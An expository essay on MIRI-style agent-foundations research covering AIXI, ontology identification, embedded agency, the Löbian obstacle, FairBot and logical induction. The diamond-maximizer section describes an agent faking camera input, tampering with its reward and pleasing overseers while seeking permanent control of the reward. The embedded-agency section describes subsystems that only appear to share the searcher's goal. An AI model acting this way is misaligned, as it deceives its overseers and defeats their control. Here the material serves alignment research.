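Hutter's own contribution, AIXI, dates from 2000 and adds actions. On each turn the agent acts, then receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. This kind of problem is called *reinforcement learning*. On turn $k$, with the last turn being $m$, AIXI chooses

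$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\;U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that, when run on a universal computer $U$, would respond to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ with exactly these observations and rewards. AIXI multiplies this total by the future reward. It then works back from the last turn, much as Shannon's ideal chess player does, averaging over the environment's possible responses and choosing the agent's best action at each turn.

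In *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 MIRI essay, Soares illustrates AIXI's power with an imaginary indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. Given enough computing power, a bounded version of AIXI would get very good at answering, because some program describes how the box behaves and AIXI tries every program. The same method would work for questions about a conversation. Soares concludes that we know, roughly, how to solve any reinforcement learning problem by brute force.

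The box has to be indestructible because AIXI chooses whichever plan has the highest predicted score. If it could break the box open and set the score to the maximum, it would very likely do so.

### What the theorems about AIXI guarantee

The theorems about AIXI are weaker than the theorems about prediction. Hutter explains why with two imaginary worlds in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one world, choosing 0 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 on every later turn, and choosing 1 leads to "hell", with no reward on any later turn. In the other world, the outcomes are swapped. Whichever action an agent picks, it ends up in hell in one of the two worlds, and it doesn't know beforehand which world it is in. So no agent can do nearly as well in every environment as an agent that knew the environment beforehand.

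Hutter proved instead that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantees little about how well AIXI does in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI because, unlike Google's self-driving system, AIXI wouldn't start out knowing a great deal about roads.

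Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the guarantee is even weaker. They proved that every agent is Pareto optimal if all computable environments count, because for any rival, some environment punishes it forever once it acts differently from the original agent.

Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Changing the language changes the number of errors Solomonoff's predictor makes by at most a constant, but a bad choice can permanently harm AIXI's behavior. For any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing, they constructed a language that gives about 99% of the weight to a world where doing anything else leads to zero reward forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI then expects less than 0.01 from acting, so it does nothing as long as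 it expects more than that from doing nothing. It never finds out that it is wrong, because the real world and the imagined one look the same to an agent that does nothing. Extra exploration can reduce this problem. Leike and Hutter think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of language.

AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter's computable version considers only programs up to $l$ bits long that run for at most $t$ steps per turn, and needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. For 300-bit programs, $2^l$ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

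AIXI is therefore a good language for stating reinforcement learning problems and a candidate definition of the ideal solution, but it provides almost no guarantees about a system that somebody could build. MIRI's argument was mainly about how AIXI states the problem and defines the ideal solution, because its researchers thought that even a perfected AIXI would solve a different problem from the one a machine in the real world faces.

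### The argument and its test for gaps

Soares's essay for MIRI makes the case for new theory from four premises:

1. It is dangerous to create a powerful AI system without understanding why it works.
2. People can build useful systems without the right theory, but they will find it harder to make them highly reliable.
3. Large parts of the theory of AI are still missing.
4. If we couldn't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal, we are probably missing some basic concepts.

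Soares defends the premise about danger with the example of Bird and Layzell's evolved radio, which tests on a simulated circuit board would not have revealed. Soares still considers testing essential, but argues that for a machine smarter than its designers, testing must be combined with an understanding of how the machine searches for solutions.

The premise about reliability rests on an imagined history. Soares thinks that researchers working on neural networks could have gone quite far without probability theory, using "half-formed ad-hoc replacements" for many of its ideas. But they could not have stated the assumption that data points are independent and come from the same distribution, or proved bounds on errors. They also could not have checked for hypotheses with a prior probability of zero, which a system can never learn. (This is what went wrong in the two cases Heckerman dropped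 from the Pathfinder trial.)

We can't rerun history without probability theory, but MYCIN is a fairly close approximation. It supports the claim that people can get far with a substitute. It supports the claim about reliability less strongly, because its advice was already as good as the specialists', and in the Pathfinder comparison probability did only modestly better than a formula closely related to MYCIN's.

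In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein say that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to create a system smarter than humans, but that people would be unlikely to succeed in aligning such a system with human interests. So a system built without the missing theory could count as evidence against their argument only if it were shown to be reliable, not just capable.

The unlimited-computing test separates open problems in AI that researchers could solve in principle from those they couldn't. In 2015, researchers could recognize objects in pictures in principle and were still learning to do it in practice. MIRI wanted to work on problems that nobody could solve even in principle. Among these it chose ones that researchers could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that people couldn't safely leave to an AI system. Soares and Fallenstein consider program verification,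 the use of proofs to check software, crucial, but the agenda leaves it out because it already had an active research community.

Hutter had made a similar observation in 2003. Unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define. The driving example shows a weakness in the test, since Google had a working self-driving system by 2014 although nobody had defined ideal driving. Failing the test shows that a definition is missing, but engineers may not need one. Soares would reply that without one they can't be highly confident in the result, a claim that critics disputed from 2016 onwards.

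### A planet-sized computer that makes diamond

Soares's main example of a problem that fails the test is how to program a computer to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. The computer is the size of Jupiter and is connected to the internet and to some robotic factories. The goal is deliberately simple, since diamond can be clearly defined as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

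Rewarding AIXI for diamonds would not reliably make it produce them, because AIXI maximizes its reward signal, and the signal has to come from something like a camera or a person with a button. If the reward depends on seeing diamonds, AIXI can hold pictures of diamonds in front of the camera. Soares considers penalizing the agent whenever its overseers catch it tampering, but expects this to work only for a time. A sufficiently capable agent would keep the overseers happy while it looked for a way to take permanent control of the reward.

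The program should therefore count diamonds in its model of the world instead of in its input. For each plan, it would add up the diamond in the predicted future, then choose the plan that leads to the most. AIXI can't do this because each of its hypotheses is an arbitrary program, and AIXI uses only the observations and rewards that the program outputs. *Ontology identification*, an article on the Alignment Forum that works through the example in detail, explains that even if a program contained a perfect model of every atom, we would have no general method for finding the atoms in it. The program might store them in any format. It might even work by simulating a different universe, whose inhabitants are clever enough to predict ours.

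So suppose we allow only hypotheses in a format we can read. Every hypothesis is a universe made of atoms, and the model represents each atom by a number for its type and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so to count diamond, the program looks for type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. We also have to tell the program where its camera is in each universe, since a list of atoms doesn't include that. The goal is then well defined.

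Real atoms, however, consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, which obey quantum mechanics. Every hypothesis the program has is about classical atoms, so when it observes the results of quantum experiments, none of its hypotheses is true, and it can't conclude that physics is different from what it assumed. According to *Ontology identification*, the simplest hypothesis that still fits would be a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the camera. The program would then try to maximize the diamond in the imaginary universe *outside* that computer. Nobody knows what the program would actually do, but there is no reason to expect it to produce much diamond.

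A human chemist would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and carry on making diamonds. Nobody had a formula for this step, even one that assumed unlimited computing power. The step also involves choices, such as whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The program could ask its programmers, but if it defines "programmers" in terms of classical atoms, it may no longer be able to find them. We could rewrite the hypotheses in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about these for only about a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

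de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already described the general problem. An *ontology*, in this sense, is the set of basic things that a model of the world contains. If an agent defines its goal in one ontology and then adopts another, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc found a solution for a limited class of models. Soares and Fallenstein call the wider problem *ontology identification*: given a goal stated in one ontology, find what it refers to in a model that uses another.

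Two assumptions of the classical theory fail in this example. Realizability fails because the true physics is not among the hypotheses. The decision table also fails, because it takes the list of outcomes as given, and a change of physics replaces that list. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no method for extending preferences to outcomes that nobody had thought of.

A realistic system would probably run into this problem whenever it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovered new physics. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would have to keep its goals stable across these levels of description. One suggestion is to restrict hypotheses to causal models, such as Bayesian networks that change over time, so that the goal could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But this fails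 if the best network simulates some other, unreadable program.

People manage such changes, so the task isn't impossible. Soares thinks we reason outwards from the middle, starting with things like people and rocks and adding deeper layers later, without ever being certain that the deepest layer we know is the last. But Soares complains that nobody can write down how this works.

### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

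The diamond example gives the computer unlimited computing power and keeps it separate from the world. Removing that separation creates another problem, *naturalized induction*, which is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner and computes its thoughts. Rob Bensinger of MIRI described it in a series of posts that began in 2013. He calls a reasoner "Cartesian" if it assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment, after Descartes's division between mind and body. Solomonoff's predictor is the standard example of a Cartesian reasoner.

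Solomonoff's predictor runs every possible environment, including the true one, so it must be larger than anything it predicts. A predictor that is part of the world can't do that, and limiting how much computation each hypothesis can use doesn't help. Soares considers a predictor that includes only environments needing at most $t$ steps of computation per turn. To run them all, the predictor needs more than $t$ steps per turn, and so does any world that contains it. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence.

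Soares lists what a theory of naturalized induction would have to specify:

- *The possible environments.* Most programs do not contain the learner at all, and nobody has a precise definition of what it means for one to contain it.
- *The score.* Solomonoff's predictor succeeds if its predictions are accurate. It is less clear whether a learner inside the world should also get credit for building a new sensor, or for making its surroundings easier to predict.
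- *The simplicity weighting.* Program length works for programs that print bits, but may not carry over to a collection of possible realities.

Acting raises further difficulties. In Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent faces a box with ten prizes. It can safely take one, or take all ten by opening the box with a code that requires an enormous amount of computing to find. The box also contains a thermometer, and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Whether the agent should try for all ten depends on how much heat its own hardware would produce while working out the code. AIXI's framework can't represent this game, because an environment in that framework responds only to the agent's *outputs*, however much computing went into choosing them.

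An obvious repair is to treat the agent's actions as further data, and have the same mixture of programs predict both actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on about the simplest environment possible, where the reward is always a copy of the last action. They proved that for some sequences of actions the mixture never settles on the rule. A standard adjustment, which rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, cures the problem in deterministic environments. It is also unclear whether an agent using the mixture would ever choose the troublesome actions. (More elaborate repairs of AIXI came both before and after this result.)

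### How much the precedents prove

MIRI had few researchers (three in 2015) and no advanced AI to study. Soares's essay argues that useful theory can come well before the technology, citing Shannon's work on chess, Kolmogorov's on probability, and that of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation.

Turing and Church are the best example. In the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, they worked out what machines can and cannot compute. Their theory was very useful once such computers existed.

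Chess is a weaker example, because machines had begun to play before Shannon. Shannon's 1950 paper, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, describes a device that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914. It used explicit rules to force checkmate with a king and rook against a king, which already refuted Poe's claim that no mechanism could play. Shannon also worked on the theory and the practical design together. He estimated that perfect play would require examining $10^{120}$ variations, assuming about 30 legal moves in each position and games of 40 moves by each side (Hsu sets out the calculation in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, 2017). He therefore aimed for a program that could play "a tolerably good game".

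Probability is an even weaker example of theory coming before practice. Bayes' rule dates from the eighteenth century, and insurers and scientists had relied on probability for generations by the time Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933. Soares is right, though, that mathematicians ran into paradoxes for a long time before the axioms.

Soares chose these examples because they succeeded. A fair test would also count attempts at foundations that led nowhere, and technologies that worked before anybody understood them. Steam engines had been in use for about a century when Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. Soares's essay mentions deep learning as a current example, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many cases application has come before theory. They claim that theory should come first where mistakes can kill people. The precedents show that developing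 such theory early is possible and sometimes very useful, but not that it is necessary for reliability, since none of them includes a comparison of systems built with a theory and without one.

### The missing tools

The agenda's section on highly reliable agent design names four areas of research, with two problems in each.

| Area | Problem | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | What does it mean to learn well about a world that contains the learner? |
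| | Ontology identification | How can a goal stated in one set of concepts be found in a model that uses another? |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | Which procedure always identifies the best action available to an agent in its environment? |
| | Logical counterfactuals | If a fixed program had given a different output, what would that imply about other programs? |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner consider cases that it hasn't yet noticed are contradictory? |
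| | Logical priors | How probable should it consider a mathematical statement before working on it? |
| Vingean reflection | Reasoning about smarter agents | How can an agent trust a successor whose actions it can't predict? |
| | Löbian obstacle | How can it trust a system that reasons as it does, given the theorems of Gödel and Löb? |

"Vingean" refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict the behaviour of anything smarter than oneself. The agenda's other two parts cover systems that tolerate their designers' mistakes, for example by not resisting correction, and how a machine could learn what people value.

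*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which first appeared as a series of posts in 2018, argues that these problems arise because a real agent is part of the world it acts on. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never needs to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside her environment. She is smaller than the world she has to model, is made of the same material as everything else in it, and can change herself. Her choice of action is also a fact about the world, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with actions she won't take.

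AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. For Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant rearrange the open problems into four groups:

- *Decision theory*: how to choose when the world is not simply a function from actions to results. This group includes logical counterfactuals and the treatment of copies of the agent.
- *Embedded world-models*: how to model a world too big to fit in one's head. Logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and changes of ontology belong here.
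- *Robust delegation*: how to build a more intelligent successor that will still serve one's goals. It combines Vingean reflection with the agenda's problems of learning values and accepting correction.
- *Subsystem alignment*: how to avoid creating parts that work against the whole.

Subsystem alignment was the main addition. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a subsystem whose only goal is to make money, and the subsystem might then propose plans that make money and destroy the world. An agent can also create a subsystem with a different goal by accident. A search over a rich enough set of programs may find one that is itself pursuing a goal, and that program has a reason to look as though it shares the searcher's goal, whether or not it does.

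Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four groups overlap heavily. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which turns a question about world-models into one about decisions. They don't expect anyone to run the finished theory as a program, any more than people run AIXI. They feel they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

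## Whether a reasoner can trust another of its own kind (from 2013)

Two of the eight problems that MIRI's agenda lists under highly reliable agent design concern an AI system that designs its own successor or rewrites its own code. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably reach superintelligence by building a less capable system that then improved itself. The safety of the final system would depend on how well the first one reasoned about its successors.

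The first system can't work out what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already know all the successor's best moves, and the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013).

An agent therefore needs general reasons to trust a smarter successor. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing verification methods to check that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war would keep coming up with strategies nobody had thought to check.

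Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a simple version of the problem, in which agents act only on proofs. They looked for agents that *tile*, meaning that each agent approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, like a repeating pattern of floor tiles. The most straightforward design fails because of Löb's theorem.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

Write $\Box P$ for the sentence of arithmetic that says "some number encodes a PA proof of $P$". In this notation, Löb's theorem is:

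$$\text{If PA proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows how odd this is using the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. The statement "If PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true" seems harmless, even to someone who has no idea whether the hypothesis is true. But if PA could prove that statement, it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

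The proof of the theorem uses three facts about PA:

- If PA proves $A$, it also proves $\Box A$, because it can check the proof.
- PA proves that $\Box(A \rightarrow B)$ and $\Box A$ together imply $\Box B$.
- PA proves that $\Box A$ implies $\Box\Box A$.

Now suppose that PA proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.

1. Use Gödel's method of self-reference to build a sentence $L$ for which PA proves: $L$ holds if and only if $\Box L \rightarrow P$. So $L$ amounts to "if PA proves this sentence, then $P$".
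2. If PA proves $L$, it proves $\Box L \rightarrow P$. It also proves $\Box L$, and so it proves $P$. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which means that it proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box P$.
3. Combining this with $\Box P \rightarrow P$, PA proves $\Box L \rightarrow P$.
4. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so PA proves $L$.
5. PA can check this proof, so it proves $\Box L$. By step 3, it proves $P$.

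If $P$ is the false statement $0 = 1$, then $\Box P \rightarrow P$ amounts to "PA is consistent", and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem also holds for stronger theories that contain PA.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. It opens a gate only after proving, from PA and a description of the dam, that doing so is safe. It is deciding whether to hand control to a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule.

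1. By reading the successor's code, the program can prove that if the successor opens a gate, the theory proves that opening it is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the program needs to prove that if the successor opens a gate, opening it *is* safe.
3. The missing link is "if the theory proves that an action is safe, then it is safe".
4. The program needs this link for every action it hasn't examined, including the dangerous ones. By Löb's theorem, if the theory proved the link for a dangerous action, it would also prove that the action is safe.

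So a sound theory can't prove the link, and the program can't approve its successor. For the same reason, the program can't prove in general that its own later decisions will be safe, even if its code never changes.

A human engineer would probably see no problem with a successor that relies on the theory, because the engineer believes the theory is sound. The program lacks this belief, so it is too cautious to hand over to any successor. But we can't give it the belief by adding the axiom "everything this theory proves is true", where "this theory" includes the new axiom. By Löb's theorem, the new theory would prove every statement, including that it is safe to open all the gates at once, so a program using it would approve any action.

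### Weaker and weaker successors

One workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent. Let $T_0$ be PA. Let $T_1$ be PA plus the axioms that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ be PA plus the same axioms about $T_1$, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a theory from proving that a weaker theory is sound, so an agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$.

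This works for 100 generations. The last agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve any successor, even a copy of itself. The designers have to choose the number of generations in advance, and each successor can prove less than its parent, although the purpose was to build smarter successors.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe an endless chain of theories. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent. The theory $S_n$ consists of PA plus axioms saying that if no number up to $n$ encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever $S_{n+1}$ proves is true. For any particular $n$, PA can check the numbers up to $n$ one by one, so each theory can prove that the next one is sound.

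Each theory in this chain is still weaker than the one before. The agents' shared axioms also can't be strong enough to prove that ZFC is consistent, because the whole chain would then be inconsistent. So the designers can't build in this belief, though they probably hold it themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded such constructions as only a partial answer.

Fallenstein and Soares later showed that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some convenient facts. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that causal graphs with a specific structure are one such environment. But proving those facts may be hard outside a simple model.

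### FairBot and the prisoner's dilemma

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, so classical game theory predicts that both will defect.

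In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied the game when the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had found a program that achieves cooperation in this setting. The program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code. Simulating the opponent is more flexible, but two programs that simply simulate each other never finish.

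FairBot uses proofs instead. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when its opponent will too.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Each seems to be waiting for the other, and most people expect both programs to search unsuccessfully and then defect. Critch put a version of this puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had. Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates" and $B$ be "the second FairBot cooperates".

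1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of $A$, so PA proves $\Box A \rightarrow B$. In the same way, PA proves $\Box B \rightarrow A$.
2. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains a proof of each, so PA proves $\Box(A \text{ and } B) \rightarrow (A \text{ and } B)$.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "$A$ and $B$". Both programs therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

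The link "if this is provable, then it is true" was missing in the dam example, but PA can prove it for the FairBots because a proof that they will cooperate *causes* them to cooperate. A proof that it is safe to open a gate has no effect on whether it is safe.

FairBot's one obvious weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot can't be exploited, and it cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

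PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects only when it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA can't rule out such a proof without proving its own consistency.

### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot depends on whether a proof of *any* length exists, and a real program can't search forever. Critch's version, FairBot$_k$, looks only for proofs of up to $k$ characters and defects if it finds none. This makes the argument harder, because proving that another proof exists also takes characters, and everything has to fit within the limit.

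Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this setting, assuming the proof system is efficient enough. It implies that two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate once $k$ is large enough. The two agents don't need the same limit or the same code, so their cooperation is much less fragile than CliqueBot's.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since removed the need to assume efficiency by proving the bounded theorem for a particular proof system, PA with names for the two moves. Earlier work had assumed, among other things, that the space needed to verify a proof inside the system grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough because the argument only needs to verify proofs much shorter than $k$.

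They wrote all of this in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the lines in about two months, while the human researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove.

The project also settled some questions that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had raised in 2022. One was what happens when FairBot$_k$ plays against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. The proof system treats the two moves symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot$_k$, it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

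Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and they expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it instead defects against everyone, given a large enough limit on its proof search. If the program finds a proof of the statement, it defects, which makes "if I cooperate" false and the whole statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, whatever the opponent does.

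The theorem shows that two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate when $k$ is above some threshold, but nobody has yet worked out how large that threshold is. Levine lists the general question as an open problem: given a proof of $\Box P \rightarrow P$ with $k$ symbols, how long can the shortest proof of $P$ be? Designers could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to decide how much searching to allow for. Levine suggests starting by tabulating the smallest successful $k$ for simple pairs of programs.

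A second open question is how long a proof must be to show that a search fails. For any number $n$, PA can prove by a finite check that no PA proof of up to $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction. The shortest proof of this has at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, but nobody knows whether about $n$ symbols are enough.

Duclaux and colleagues studied a version of PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both its searches. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot$_k$ if a certain proof fits within the limit, and defects if it doesn't. Showing that the proof fits would answer the open question about consistency, so we don't yet know whether this version keeps the cooperation that Barasz and colleagues proved for unlimited searches.

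These theorems give guarantees about completely specified programs, but the programs are impractical. Trying every proof up to a large $k$ would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues proved how the programs would behave rather than running them.

### Agents that act without proofs

An obvious objection to the Löbian obstacle is that practical systems don't wait for proofs before they act. An agent could approve its successor because the successor is very probably safe, much as people trust colleagues without proof that they are always right.

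Soares and Fallenstein expected most reasoning by advanced AI to involve uncertainty, but thought an agent might need something close to formal proof before modifying itself. People already often use formal logic for software that has to be extremely reliable, such as autopilots. Small risks also add up over many modifications. If a system rewrites itself a billion times, with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a serious mistake each time, it has only about a 37% chance of making no serious mistakes.

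Their other reply is that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics "in a straightforward way". For example, suppose a reasoner is certain of everything it can prove and everything that follows from its certainties, and always knows what it is certain of. If we replace "PA proves" with "the reasoner is certain", the three facts behind Löb's theorem still hold, and so does the theorem.

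This argument is much weaker for a reasoner that is only fairly confident. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to $A$ and 0.9 to $A \rightarrow B$, the laws of probability guarantee only that $B$ has a probability of at least 0.8. Each step can lose some confidence, so the proof of Löb's theorem no longer works as it stands.

According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. But Armstrong didn't show that such agents *would* approve similar successors. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance.

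The Löbian obstacle is therefore a proven limit on agents that require proof, but only weak evidence of a problem for probabilistic agents. Probabilistic agents still need a sensible way to assign probabilities to unproved claims about a successor's reasoning. No satisfactory method existed in 2014, though the logical inductors of 2016 can trust their own future probabilities in a limited sense.

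## Probabilities for statements not yet proved (logical induction, 2016)

In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues say Zhang's result tempted them to become more confident in the conjecture, and ask how much more confident they should be. Bayes' rule can't answer this, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and so learns nothing from a new proof.

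An AI system that reasons about other programs has the same problem. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some confidence about what the program will do before it has a proof.

### Attempts before 2016

In 1964, Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities to be *coherent* with a theory such as PA. Every theorem has probability 1, every disprovable sentence has probability 0, and if the theory proves that $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, then $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$. Such probabilities are equivalent to a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to settle every sentence the theory leaves open.

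In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement. Roughly, a person's probabilities have to be consistent with an implication only once the person knows about it. This allows someone to doubt a theorem without having seen its proof, but it doesn't determine *how much* they should doubt it. Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ could assign a probability of either 10% or 90% to its being a 7 and still meet the requirement.

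In 1983, Daniel Garber addressed a related puzzle, the *problem of old evidence*. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein showed that general relativity explains it, yet they counted the anomaly as strong evidence for the theory. Conditioning on the anomaly could have no effect, because everyone was already sure of it. Garber suggested that physicists had learned that the theory ($T$) *implies* the anomaly ($E$). He treated "$T$ implies $E$" as a separate statement with its own probability, and required only that anyone certain of both $T$ and "$T$ implies $E$" also be certain of $E$.

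For a broad class of reasoners that treat implications as evidence, a person who chooses which true implications to reveal can push a statement's probability up or down almost at will. This is because learning that $A$ implies $B$ tends to make $A$ less probable and $B$ more probable. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives the example of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Its proof uses the axiom of choice, so learning about the theorem may make someone doubt the axiom. Sam Eisenstat later found a way of updating, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, that avoids this manipulation and still converges to coherent probabilities.

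Other researchers looked for a *logical prior*, the probabilities a reasoner should start with before trying to prove anything. Abram Demski proposed one in 2012. His procedure draws sentences at random, giving every sentence some chance, and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. A sentence's prior probability is the chance that it is ever kept. A program can't always determine whether a sentence is consistent with the others, but it can treat the sentence as consistent until it finds a contradiction, and then revise its estimate. Demski's probabilities are therefore *computable in the limit*, meaning that a program's successive estimates approach them, but with no guarantee at any step of how close the latest estimate is. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant that samples programs instead of sentences.

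Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a reasoner that could also learn general laws from examples. As it checks more and more numbers and finds that they all have some property $\psi$, its probability that *every* number has the property should approach 1. For this they used a requirement now known as the *Gaifman condition*:

$$P(\text{every } x \text{ has } \psi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P(\psi(0) \text{ and } \psi(1) \text{ and} \ldots \text{and } \psi(n))$$

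Hutter and colleagues proved that some probability assignments satisfy both this condition and the others they wanted, including one against ruling out possibilities too early.

However, no program can approximate such probabilities. Will Sawin and Demski proved a version of this at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes it. Suppose a program revises its probabilities over time, becomes certain of every true statement of the form "every $x$ has $\psi$" (where a computer can check $\psi$ for each $x$), and meets some plausible coherence conditions. Then it ends up assigning arbitrarily low probabilities to some short *true* statements of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$".

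A sentence that refers to itself shows why. Let $S$ be the sentence "for every day, there is a later day on which the program gives $S$ a probability below 1%".

1. Suppose $S$ is false. Then after some day $m$, the program always gives $S$ at least 1%.
2. "On every day after $m$, the program gives $S$ at least 1%" is then a true general statement, and a computer can check each day by running the program. So the program becomes certain of it.
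3. That statement implies that $S$ is false, so the probability of $S$ must fall to 0. This contradicts step 1.
4. So $S$ is true. Its probability is below 1% on infinitely many days, and if it settles down at all, it settles at 1% or less.

The same argument works with any smaller percentage.

In the same year, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues reached a more encouraging result about self-reference, showing that probabilities come very close to escaping the limit that Tarski's theorem places on definitions of truth. They proved that there is a coherent probability function $P$, covering sentences that mention $P$ itself, that gives probability 1 to "$a < P(A) < b$" whenever $P(A)$ lies strictly between $a$ and $b$.

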